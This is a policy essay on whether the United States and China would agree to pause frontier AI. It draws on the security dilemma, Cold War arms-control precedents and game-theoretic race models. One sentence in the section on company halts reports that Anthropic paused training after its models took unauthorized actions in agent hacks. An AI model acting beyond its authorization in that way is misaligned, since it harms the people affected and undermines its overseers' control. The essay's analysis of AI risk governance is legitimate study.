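# Would the United States and China Pause AI Development? Security Incentives and Extinction Risk

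## What a pause is and how the claim can be tested

A pause in AI development is a halt to work on AI systems more capable than today's, either for a set time or until developers meet some condition. Its supporters want one because they think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had agreed to one. The usual explanation is national security: each government fears that if it stops, the other will carry on and win. Other explanations fit many of the same facts, so telling them apart takes some care.

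In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google backed a coordinated slowdown the same weekend, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). On September 13 President Trump replied that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins". In November he still held that view, telling a summit in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" and that he opposed anything to "control or stifle" it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Beijing and Washington have agreed to keep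 talking and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, but VOA, which the US government funds, describes both countries as racing for a strategic advantage.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and processing power that companies use to train and run models. The longest and most expensive stage is pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. But on September 29, 2026, Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "Artificial Intelligence", as IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) reported, so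 an American official who speaks of "SI" may only mean existing AI, such as a chatbot.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and helped found the field, has put it at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but his figure covers more than extinction and isn't directly comparable with Hinton's. Believed risk is the probability that a decision-maker has in mind, and it matters more than the true risk for explaining what a government does.

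### Four things that people call a pause

In the plainest sense, a pause is a halt to training above some threshold, which a regulator could set in compute or in measured capability. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants a halt to all frontier development. AP reports that the group launched a seven-figure campaign in early December, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, and that its director thinks a halt would give Congress time to write good laws. Only a government could impose a halt on a whole industry, and one government could do so alone. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks the United States should stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing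 regardless, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

Companies have also halted work on their own. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic stopped some training for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It later moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that hold what a model has learned; Landymore (2026) quotes Amodei's reasons in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Each halt applied to only one company. Anthropic continued its smaller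 research runs throughout the delay, UA.News notes, and its competitors had no obligation to wait.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He would start with single companies, then move on to coordination among companies in democracies, some of which would need government help because of legal obstacles. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In late November he added proposals for American legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two that would affect the pace of development. One is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. The other is a regulator with power to block the training of models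 that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

That regulator could produce something very like a pause. A company that could not meet the safety condition would have to stop, and if no company could meet it, the whole national industry would stop. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether the regulation amounts to a pause depends on how hard the condition is to meet, and he proposes no numbers for it.

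A ban on superintelligence permanently forbids one kind of system and leaves weaker ones legal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to do this (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Congress can pass such a law without China, but a ban meant to keep superintelligence from existing anywhere would need both countries. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) takes a milder position. It favors limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. NDTV Profit reports that the company has in mind shared industry standards, with limits that could loosen as confidence in safety grows.

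Finally, a company can delay release, holding back a finished model for longer while it runs tests, either by choice or because a government requires it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that this is not pacing, since capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. A delay might even help the United States, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer recent ones to learn from. A government's acceptance of release delays is therefore very little evidence of whether it would accept a pause.

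### Why the question centers on two states

American and Chinese companies are far ahead of all others in frontier AI, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. A pause in any third country would change little, but if either of these two paused, the other would have a chance to gain ground. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow closely on American work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

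Whether the United States could slow down alone depends on how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead, so he concludes that China probably has to be part of any solution. ChinaTalk examines more modest slowdowns and concludes that the United States could probably make them and keep its lead. Both could be right, since the United States may not need China's consent for a few months of extra caution but almost certainly would for a pause of several years.

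Two such states face what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make its rival less safe, so both arm even if neither wants war. The classic treatment is *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). In an essay on arms control, Jervis traced the problem to the absence of any authority above states, which leaves each preoccupied with its own protection.

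One of Jervis's illustrations is a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a lot of money without changing its military position. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis observed that it omitted a fourth possibility, that neither side would build, and that this strongly biased the analysis. A joint pause is the equivalent possibility for AI.

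Jervis also argued that states cooperate more easily when they would lose little by being cheated and gain little by cheating, when mutual restraint brings large benefits and mutual arming does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. The belief that the first country to reach human-level AI wins outright, which The Cairo Review finds especially among American policymakers and think tanks, makes cooperation harder because it raises both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated. The belief that racing could end in extinction makes restraint more attractive because it raises the expected harm from mutual arming. The rivalry could therefore end in a race or a deal, depending on which belief the leaders hold more firmly.

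The severity of the dilemma also depends on technology. It is milder when defense has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. With AI, the two kinds of preparation are probably hard to tell apart, because a model that can find software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for attackers to use.

*The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later commentary on Jervis's article, stresses that his argument explains how states with fundamentally compatible goals end up in competition. If either the United States or China wants dominance for its own sake, the argument does not apply, and reassurance will not stop that country.

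### Three explanations and what would separate them

Suppose that a leader weighs a pause by comparing what it would save with what it would cost. Let *p* be the amount by which the leader thinks a pause would cut the chance of disaster, *D* the size of the disaster, *S* the expected loss from a rival pulling ahead, and *E* the economic gains that the pause would postpone or forgo. The leader refuses when

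*p* × *D* < *S* + *E*.

This leaves out many factors, such as pressure from voters and donors, but it shows where the explanations differ. In the security explanation, *S* is the obstacle because leaders fear losing to a rival. In a second, leaders do not believe the extinction warnings, so *p* is close to zero. In a third, they may take the warnings seriously but still think *E* is too large to give up.

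A pause that the rival can be shown to share is the best single test, because it removes most of *S* and leaves the other terms nearly unchanged. A leader whose real worry is the rival country should accept such a pause and take a strong interest in verification, meaning ways to check that the other side is keeping its word. Whether verification is enough depends on the kind of game the two sides are playing. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint once it trusts the other, so good information may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so an agreement also needs a penalty for cheating. Theorists have used games like these to build formal models of AI races.

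| Event | If leaders fear the rival | If leaders disbelieve the warnings | If leaders want the economic gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival offers a pause that others can check | They accept | They refuse | They refuse, or ask to exempt profitable products |
| Their country's lead grows | They become readier to slow down alone | No change | No change |
| AI causes a serious accident | They wait for the rival to move too | They become readier to pause | They move only if the accident hurts markets |
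| The rival wants to buy advanced chips | They refuse to sell | No clear prediction | They sell |

The predictions are tendencies. A leader who wants dominance, not just safety, would see a growing lead as a reason to continue. The evidence from the chip trade is already mixed. VOA notes that the United States restricts China's access to high-end chips but licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors.

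Often one person holds all three views. Amodei rejects a pause in a single sentence on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Trump's remarks of September 13 combined disbelief with rivalry, and AP reports that he also sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market. Simply counting the reasons leaders give can therefore mislead. When *p* is near zero, even a slight worry about the rival is enough to make a leader refuse a pause. A president could then sincerely cite China even though a Chinese pause would not change his mind. It is more useful to ask what change in circumstances would reverse each government's refusal, since a joint pause fails if either one declines.

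### Which evidence counts for more

Acts that harm the actor's own interests deserve the most weight, because someone insincere would be unlikely to take them. Halting its own leading AI companies would be such an act for a government. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", as quoted by NDTV Profit. But OpenAI is the one judging how much the pause set it back, and the pause is evidence about what executives believe, which may be far from what Trump or Xi Jinping believes.

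A speaker who offers to stop if the other side stops, with a way to check, risks having the offer accepted, and the terms show which obstacle the speaker cares about. But a speaker who expects a refusal risks little, so the other side has to accept the offer to find out whether the speaker means it. Ahead of the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged American officials to discuss with Beijing how both could moderate the speed of AI development. It argued that, despite the lack of trust, it would be more foolish to leave the opening untested. Some conditional promises can't be tested this way. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, but nobody outside the company can observe when that condition is met.

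Public statements rank last as evidence because they may be bargaining. A leader who would accept a joint pause can still denounce the idea to get better terms, and one who has no intention of pausing can praise caution at a summit. Audiences already discount what the companies say. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic made its appeal in June 2026, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Anthropic has also urged Washington to tighten chip controls so that democracies gain a commanding lead over China, which gives Beijing another reason to suspect its calls for restraint. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the companies' fears as overblown or self-serving.

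Trump's phrase about "things that won't happen" is therefore only weak evidence that he disbelieves the warnings. It would be much stronger evidence if he also rejected a Chinese offer that American inspectors could verify.

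## When rival powers held back before AI, 1946 to 1991

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits on several weapons that at least one of them valued, and they accepted some of those limits while preparing for war with each other. People who think an AI pause is hopeless often rely on the claim that great powers never restrain a technology they believe will decide who is stronger, and the Cold War is the best test of that claim.

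The claim can easily become circular, because whenever two rivals give up a weapon, someone can reply that they must not have thought it decisive. Looking at what officials said about a weapon's value before they agreed to limit it helps avoid this.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials seriously considered giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea from the physicist Niels Bohr, who urged it on President Roosevelt in 1944, to a State Department report of March 1946. The report's drafters, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not work, so they wanted a United Nations agency to own all the raw material for bombs and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far behind if the arrangement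 collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal, made its terms tougher. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and punishment might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn what the Soviets had and then walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained at the time that Moscow held only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium reserves, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go ahead with the deal.

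A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to disarm first.

American officials feared losing the atomic bomb, which made up for their small postwar army in Europe. Soviet leaders feared that inspections would reveal targets for an attack on their bomb program, and that any UN agency would really be an American one. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that could have satisfied both. Access good enough to convince American officials that the Soviets had no secret program would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's existence.

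In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

The Baruch Plan is the best evidence for the general claim, since some American officials called the bomb "the winning weapon" and Stalin was determined to have his own. But Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that American policymakers worried too little about an arms race, which was another obstacle. Many were sure they could stay ahead, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Stalin does not appear to have feared the bomb's effects or the race that followed, although historians know much less about Soviet thinking. So both governments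 thought restraint was very risky and would prevent little harm.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

Twelve years after the Baruch Plan, the same rivals stopped testing nuclear weapons, even though their weapons designers relied on the tests. Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had set off 231 test explosions in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and public alarm grew after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

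In March 1958 the Soviets announced a halt to their nuclear tests, which put Washington under heavy political pressure. President Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could police a ban. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviets and British did too. All three countries rushed through some last tests before stopping. The moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

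The three governments meant to use the time to negotiate a permanent ban, but they could not agree on inspections. A small underground test can look like an earthquake on distant instruments, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. They first asked for about 20 visits a year and later for eight to ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviets offered two or three, and at times none. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called inspection a cover for spying. He had a reason to refuse it even if he did not plan to cheat, because he later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

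Generals on both sides pressed to resume nuclear testing, and the Soviet Union did so first, during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Its negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, said the United States was ahead in weapons development and the Soviet Union could not let it keep that advantage, according to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as all three testing powers had exploded in the atmosphere from 1953 to 1958.

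A ban on atmospheric tests alone needed no inspectors, since each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one in September 1961, but Moscow insisted on a comprehensive ban, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to agree. In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out even two or three inspections, and the negotiators turned to the narrower ban, which they finished in ten days. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground.

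That April, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that only vigorous testing "in all environments" could secure superiority in nuclear weapons. They accepted the treaty once Kennedy met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring, and American agencies began preparing larger underground tests the same month the three governments signed it. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success that also helped the superpowers keep developing weapons, because it made underground tests routine. The National Security Archive (2013) found that some of those tests leaked radioactivity across borders, and that both superpowers avoided public accusations about possible breaches.

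The moratorium shows that rivals can hold back. For almost three years both governments gave up tests that their military leaders considered vital. But they kept making warheads, and the halt ended when the side that thought it was behind decided it could not wait any longer.

### Missile defenses

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming warheads. A rival may respond by building more missiles to get through, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains. A good enough defense might also tempt its owner to strike first, since it could stop the few enemy missiles that survived the attack. According to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a 1967 summit that defenses could set off an arms race, and Kosygin rejected the argument. The Soviet government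 signed a treaty based on that argument in 1972.

The treaty allowed each country two defended areas with at most 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol cut the number of areas to one. The Soviets kept their site around Moscow and the Americans kept theirs beside a missile field in North Dakota. Neither could shield its whole territory, so each remained exposed to the other's retaliation. Both sides also promised not to develop or test systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers (treaty text, 1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). That promise is the closest thing in these cases to a halt on development. However, laboratory research on every kind of missile defense remained legal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*.

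Each country monitored the other with satellites and similar means, without inspectors on the ground, and promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide anything from it. This worked because radars and launchers are large and stand in the open. In 1983 American satellites spotted a big radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then took the radar down.

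The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted almost 30 years. In December 2001, the United States gave notice that it would leave to build a national missile defense, and it left six months later, as the treaty allowed. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, presents the wider Cold War arms talks as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. Rivals can do so, but this treaty limited missile defenses, whose value many officials already doubted. The United States closed its only missile defense site in 1976, a few months after it became fully operational.

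### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. It destroyed its stockpile over the next three years and kept only defensive research. Officials reasoned that the weapons were unpredictable, that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States gave up a program that, after 25 years of work, "had finally reached fruition", according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

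The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons but had no inspection system. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Monitoring would have been hard anyway, because a fermenter that makes vaccines can also make anthrax, and satellite images cannot show which it is making.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its bioweapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program from defectors after 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted it had existed. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist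 in the program, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

### The record as a whole

| Case | Military value, as leaders saw it | Ease of verification | Effect on the leading side | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high | Very hard without intrusive inspection | The United States would have lost its monopoly, but only at the end | It never began |
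| Test moratorium, 1958 | High | Easy in the atmosphere, hard underground | Helped preserve the American lead in warhead design | Almost three years |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | High for testing in general, lower for atmospheric tests | Easy | Small, since underground tests continued | Past the end of the Cold War |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Disputed | Fairly easy by satellite | Each side kept one site | Almost 30 years |
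| Biological weapons, 1969 and 1972 | Low in Washington, high in Moscow | Very hard | The United States gave up a working program | Lasting in the United States; the Soviet Union never complied |

The claim is wrong as a universal rule. Rival powers have stopped work that their own generals wanted to continue, and the United States gave up one class of weapon without a promise in return. But the record does fit a narrower version of the claim, since none of these cases shows two rivals accepting lasting limits on a weapon that both thought decisive. Limits lasted where each side could check them from a distance and still keep most of what it wanted. Five cases, one of which never produced an agreement, are too few to separate the effects of those two conditions, because both were present in 1963 and 1972.

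In 1946 and again in 1961, Moscow saw restraint as a way to keep the Soviet Union in second place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not find a proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage. China, whose models trail American ones by several months, could object to a pause for the same reason. But a pause also stops the leader from pulling further ahead, so whether the weaker side gains depends on whether it expects to catch up.

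### Where AI differs

Governments owned the early nuclear programs, and nuclear energy had little commercial value. In the 1963 talks the United States gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions to get a withdrawal clause, and the exchange took only a few days. AI is already used across the economy, so a pause would impose greater losses on people who have nothing to do with weapons. Private companies build most of it, so a government would have to restrain firms that can lobby against the limits. But governments can also regulate those firms without giving up a weapon of their own, an option they lacked with the bomb.

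Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack. That made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits in 1972. Nobody has identified a comparable level of AI capability at which a country could safely stop competing. AI also looks harder to monitor than missiles, because ordinary businesses use the same chips and much of the same software.

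One reason restraint could be easier with AI is that a system that escapes human control could kill the people who built it along with everyone else, whereas an atomic bomb mainly endangers the people it is aimed at. A country that secretly broke a pause might then gain nothing from winning, so it would have a selfish reason to comply even if it distrusted its rival. This brings the situation closer to a stag hunt. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly argue that, for existentially dangerous technology in general, radical cooperation becomes more feasible when failure would be terrible and most actors' long-term interests align.

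This helps only if leaders believe in the danger. A leader who thinks the warnings are wrong sees an ordinary competition. Partial belief may even make matters worse, since a leader who thinks only a careless developer would cause a disaster has a reason to develop AI before a careless rival does.

The Cold War record gives this reply some support, because some weapons harmed the countries that made them. Burr and Montford report that a US government study completed in 2001 tentatively linked fallout to more than 11,000 American deaths, yet in the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that testing damaged health. According to the Office of the Historian, the note-taker at a White House meeting in April 1962 wrote that everyone except Kennedy seemed to think radiation in milk "was no real problem". A Soviet weapon killed Soviet citizens in Sverdlovsk, and the program continued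 for another decade.

Fallout eventually helped produce a treaty, after scientists measured it in the food supply and the public demanded action. But the two governments could remove most of that danger by testing underground, without giving up the weapons. If AI's dangers come from the capabilities themselves, developers would have no similar way to remove the risk while keeping the capabilities. Leaders might also have to act on less evidence. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while Zaidi and Dafoe note that the accident risks of AI depend more on theory and can seem fantastic.

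## Models of a race that everyone can lose, 2013 to 2025

Unlike fallout in food, the chance that a future AI kills everyone can't be measured, so researchers have turned to game theory to study how rivals behave when the winner of a race gains a great deal and any racer might cause a disaster that hits them all. Their models can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they can show which beliefs would lead a sensible government to race, and whether fear of a rival alone would be enough.

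### Skipping precautions to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Later papers have extended their model. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

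Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which among *n* equal teams happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

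*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

and teams choose complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With two teams, total enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams were only half as hostile, it would fall to zero.

Knowing more about capabilities generally makes this race more dangerous. For two fully hostile teams and μ = 2, the formulas give zero risk when neither team knows either team's capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both know both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay in front. But when enmity is low and capability counts for little, open information can be safer than private information.

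Every team in this model knows exactly what risk it is running but accepts it because a rival might win. Fear of a rival can therefore produce a very dangerous race even when everyone believes the warnings. But the teams choose only how carefully to build, not whether to build, so the model is more informative about pacing than about a pause. Nobody knows the value of μ for AI, and the percentages are useful only for comparing one case with another.

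### Laggards and uncertainty

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability

exp(*m* × *k*₁) / [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)].

The number *m*, called decisiveness, determines how much a small lead matters. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, and 73 percent of the time when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners then gives a state a much better chance of winning.

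Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but both cut safety sharply if they find they are close. In the main numerical example, openness makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force couldn't check this and believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. On this reading, honest disclosure might have prevented the race. However, the mistaken estimate can't be the whole explanation. The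 United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it knew it was ahead.

Their account of the atomic bomb fits the model better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. American spending rose steeply, scientists stopped publishing, and the project tested a bomb despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If leaders come to believe that more compute reliably produces better AI, they may see the AI race as decisive in the same way.

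*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) looks more closely at the state that is behind. In each round of its model, two states choose at the same time whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Deploying early improves a state's chance of winning but may cause a disaster for both. Each state's knowledge grows by chance, and the technology is safe once that knowledge reaches the highest of three levels.

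According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard tends to avoid the risky technology unless it catches up, provided that it is either too weak to have a real hope of winning or only moderately hostile and able to accept its rival's victory. A hostile laggard that is close enough to have a chance is more dangerous, because it expects to lose if it waits and so it gambles. If it draws level, it can become more careful, since it can then get the same performance from a technology it understands better. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader.

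Safety improvements can also make disaster more likely. In one low-enmity example, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster is below about 17 percent per attempt. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard holds back, and above 20 percent the leader does too. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both to deploy, raising the overall chance of disaster. This restraint needs no treaty, but it applies only to deployment. Both states keep learning while they wait, so it is closer to a delayed release than a pause.

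China's models trail American ones by several months. If China's leaders see an American victory as intolerable, China could be the kind of laggard that gambles. Widening the American lead would then reduce the danger only if China fell so far behind that it gave up. Stafford and colleagues caution against drawing such a general lesson from the model, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better than adjusting the gap. In their results, higher enmity never lowers the risk. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes a bargain in which the laggard gives up a technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, whether that bargain can hold depends on the size of the gap.

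### A worked example

Most of these models leave out a pause that both sides keep, but a much simpler game can include one. The payoffs here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Winning the race is worth 100 to a state, a win by its rival −50, a mutual pause 40, and a disaster −1,000. If both states race, each is equally likely to win. If either races, a disaster occurs with probability *p*.

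Against a rival that pauses, a state gets 40 if it pauses too. If it races, it gets 100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. Pausing is better when *p* is greater than 60/1,100, or about 5.5 percent.

| Outcome for a state | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 89 | −10 | −120 |
| Both race | 14.75 | −77.5 | −180 |
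| It pauses and the rival races | −59.5 | −145 | −240 |

At 1 percent the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 14.75, although both would have got 40 if neither had raced.

At 10 percent the game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each state would keep pausing as long as the other did, but neither wants to pause alone. Both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one the states reach depends on trust.

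Whether a state should pause depends on *q*, the probability that its rival pauses. At *p* = 10 percent, a state gains 50 by pausing if the rival pauses (40 instead of −10) and loses 67.5 if the rival races (−145 instead of −77.5). Pausing is worthwhile when 50*q* is at least 67.5 × (1 − *q*), which requires *q* to be at least about 57 percent. At *p* = 20 percent, the required probability falls to 27 percent.

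These results depend on what leaders think is at stake. If winning is worth 200 instead of 100, the game does not become a stag hunt until *p* exceeds 13.3 percent. Someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world therefore needs to believe the risk is much higher before a joint pause looks attractive. If a pause postpones so many economic benefits that it is worth only 10 to each side, the threshold is 8.2 percent.

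Fear of defeat works differently, by raising how sure a leader must be that the rival will pause. Suppose a leader counts a rival's victory as −500 instead of −50. The threshold stays at 5.5 percent, because a rival that is pausing cannot win, but at *p* = 10 percent the leader now needs to be 84 percent sure that the rival will pause. Verification can provide that kind of assurance, but it cannot sway a leader who puts *p* at 1 percent, who would break the pause even if certain that the rival was keeping it.

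One leader's doubt about the risk is enough to prevent a pause. If one leader puts the risk at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent, the first will race. The second, knowing this, will race too, because racing has a payoff of −180, compared with −240 for pausing alone. The second leader could then truthfully blame the rival, even though the obstacle was the first leader's disbelief in the risk.

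In this example, a state never gains by pausing alone. Against a racing rival, it gets 25 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* by racing and −50 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* by pausing. The disaster term cancels out, leaving racing ahead by 75 × (1 − *p*), and this would hold even if the disaster were ten times worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which the fear of coming second leads players to race however large the catastrophe is. This is the best argument against expecting danger alone to stop a race. In the worked example, though, it applies only when the rival is racing, and the size of the disaster matters a great deal if the rival pauses.

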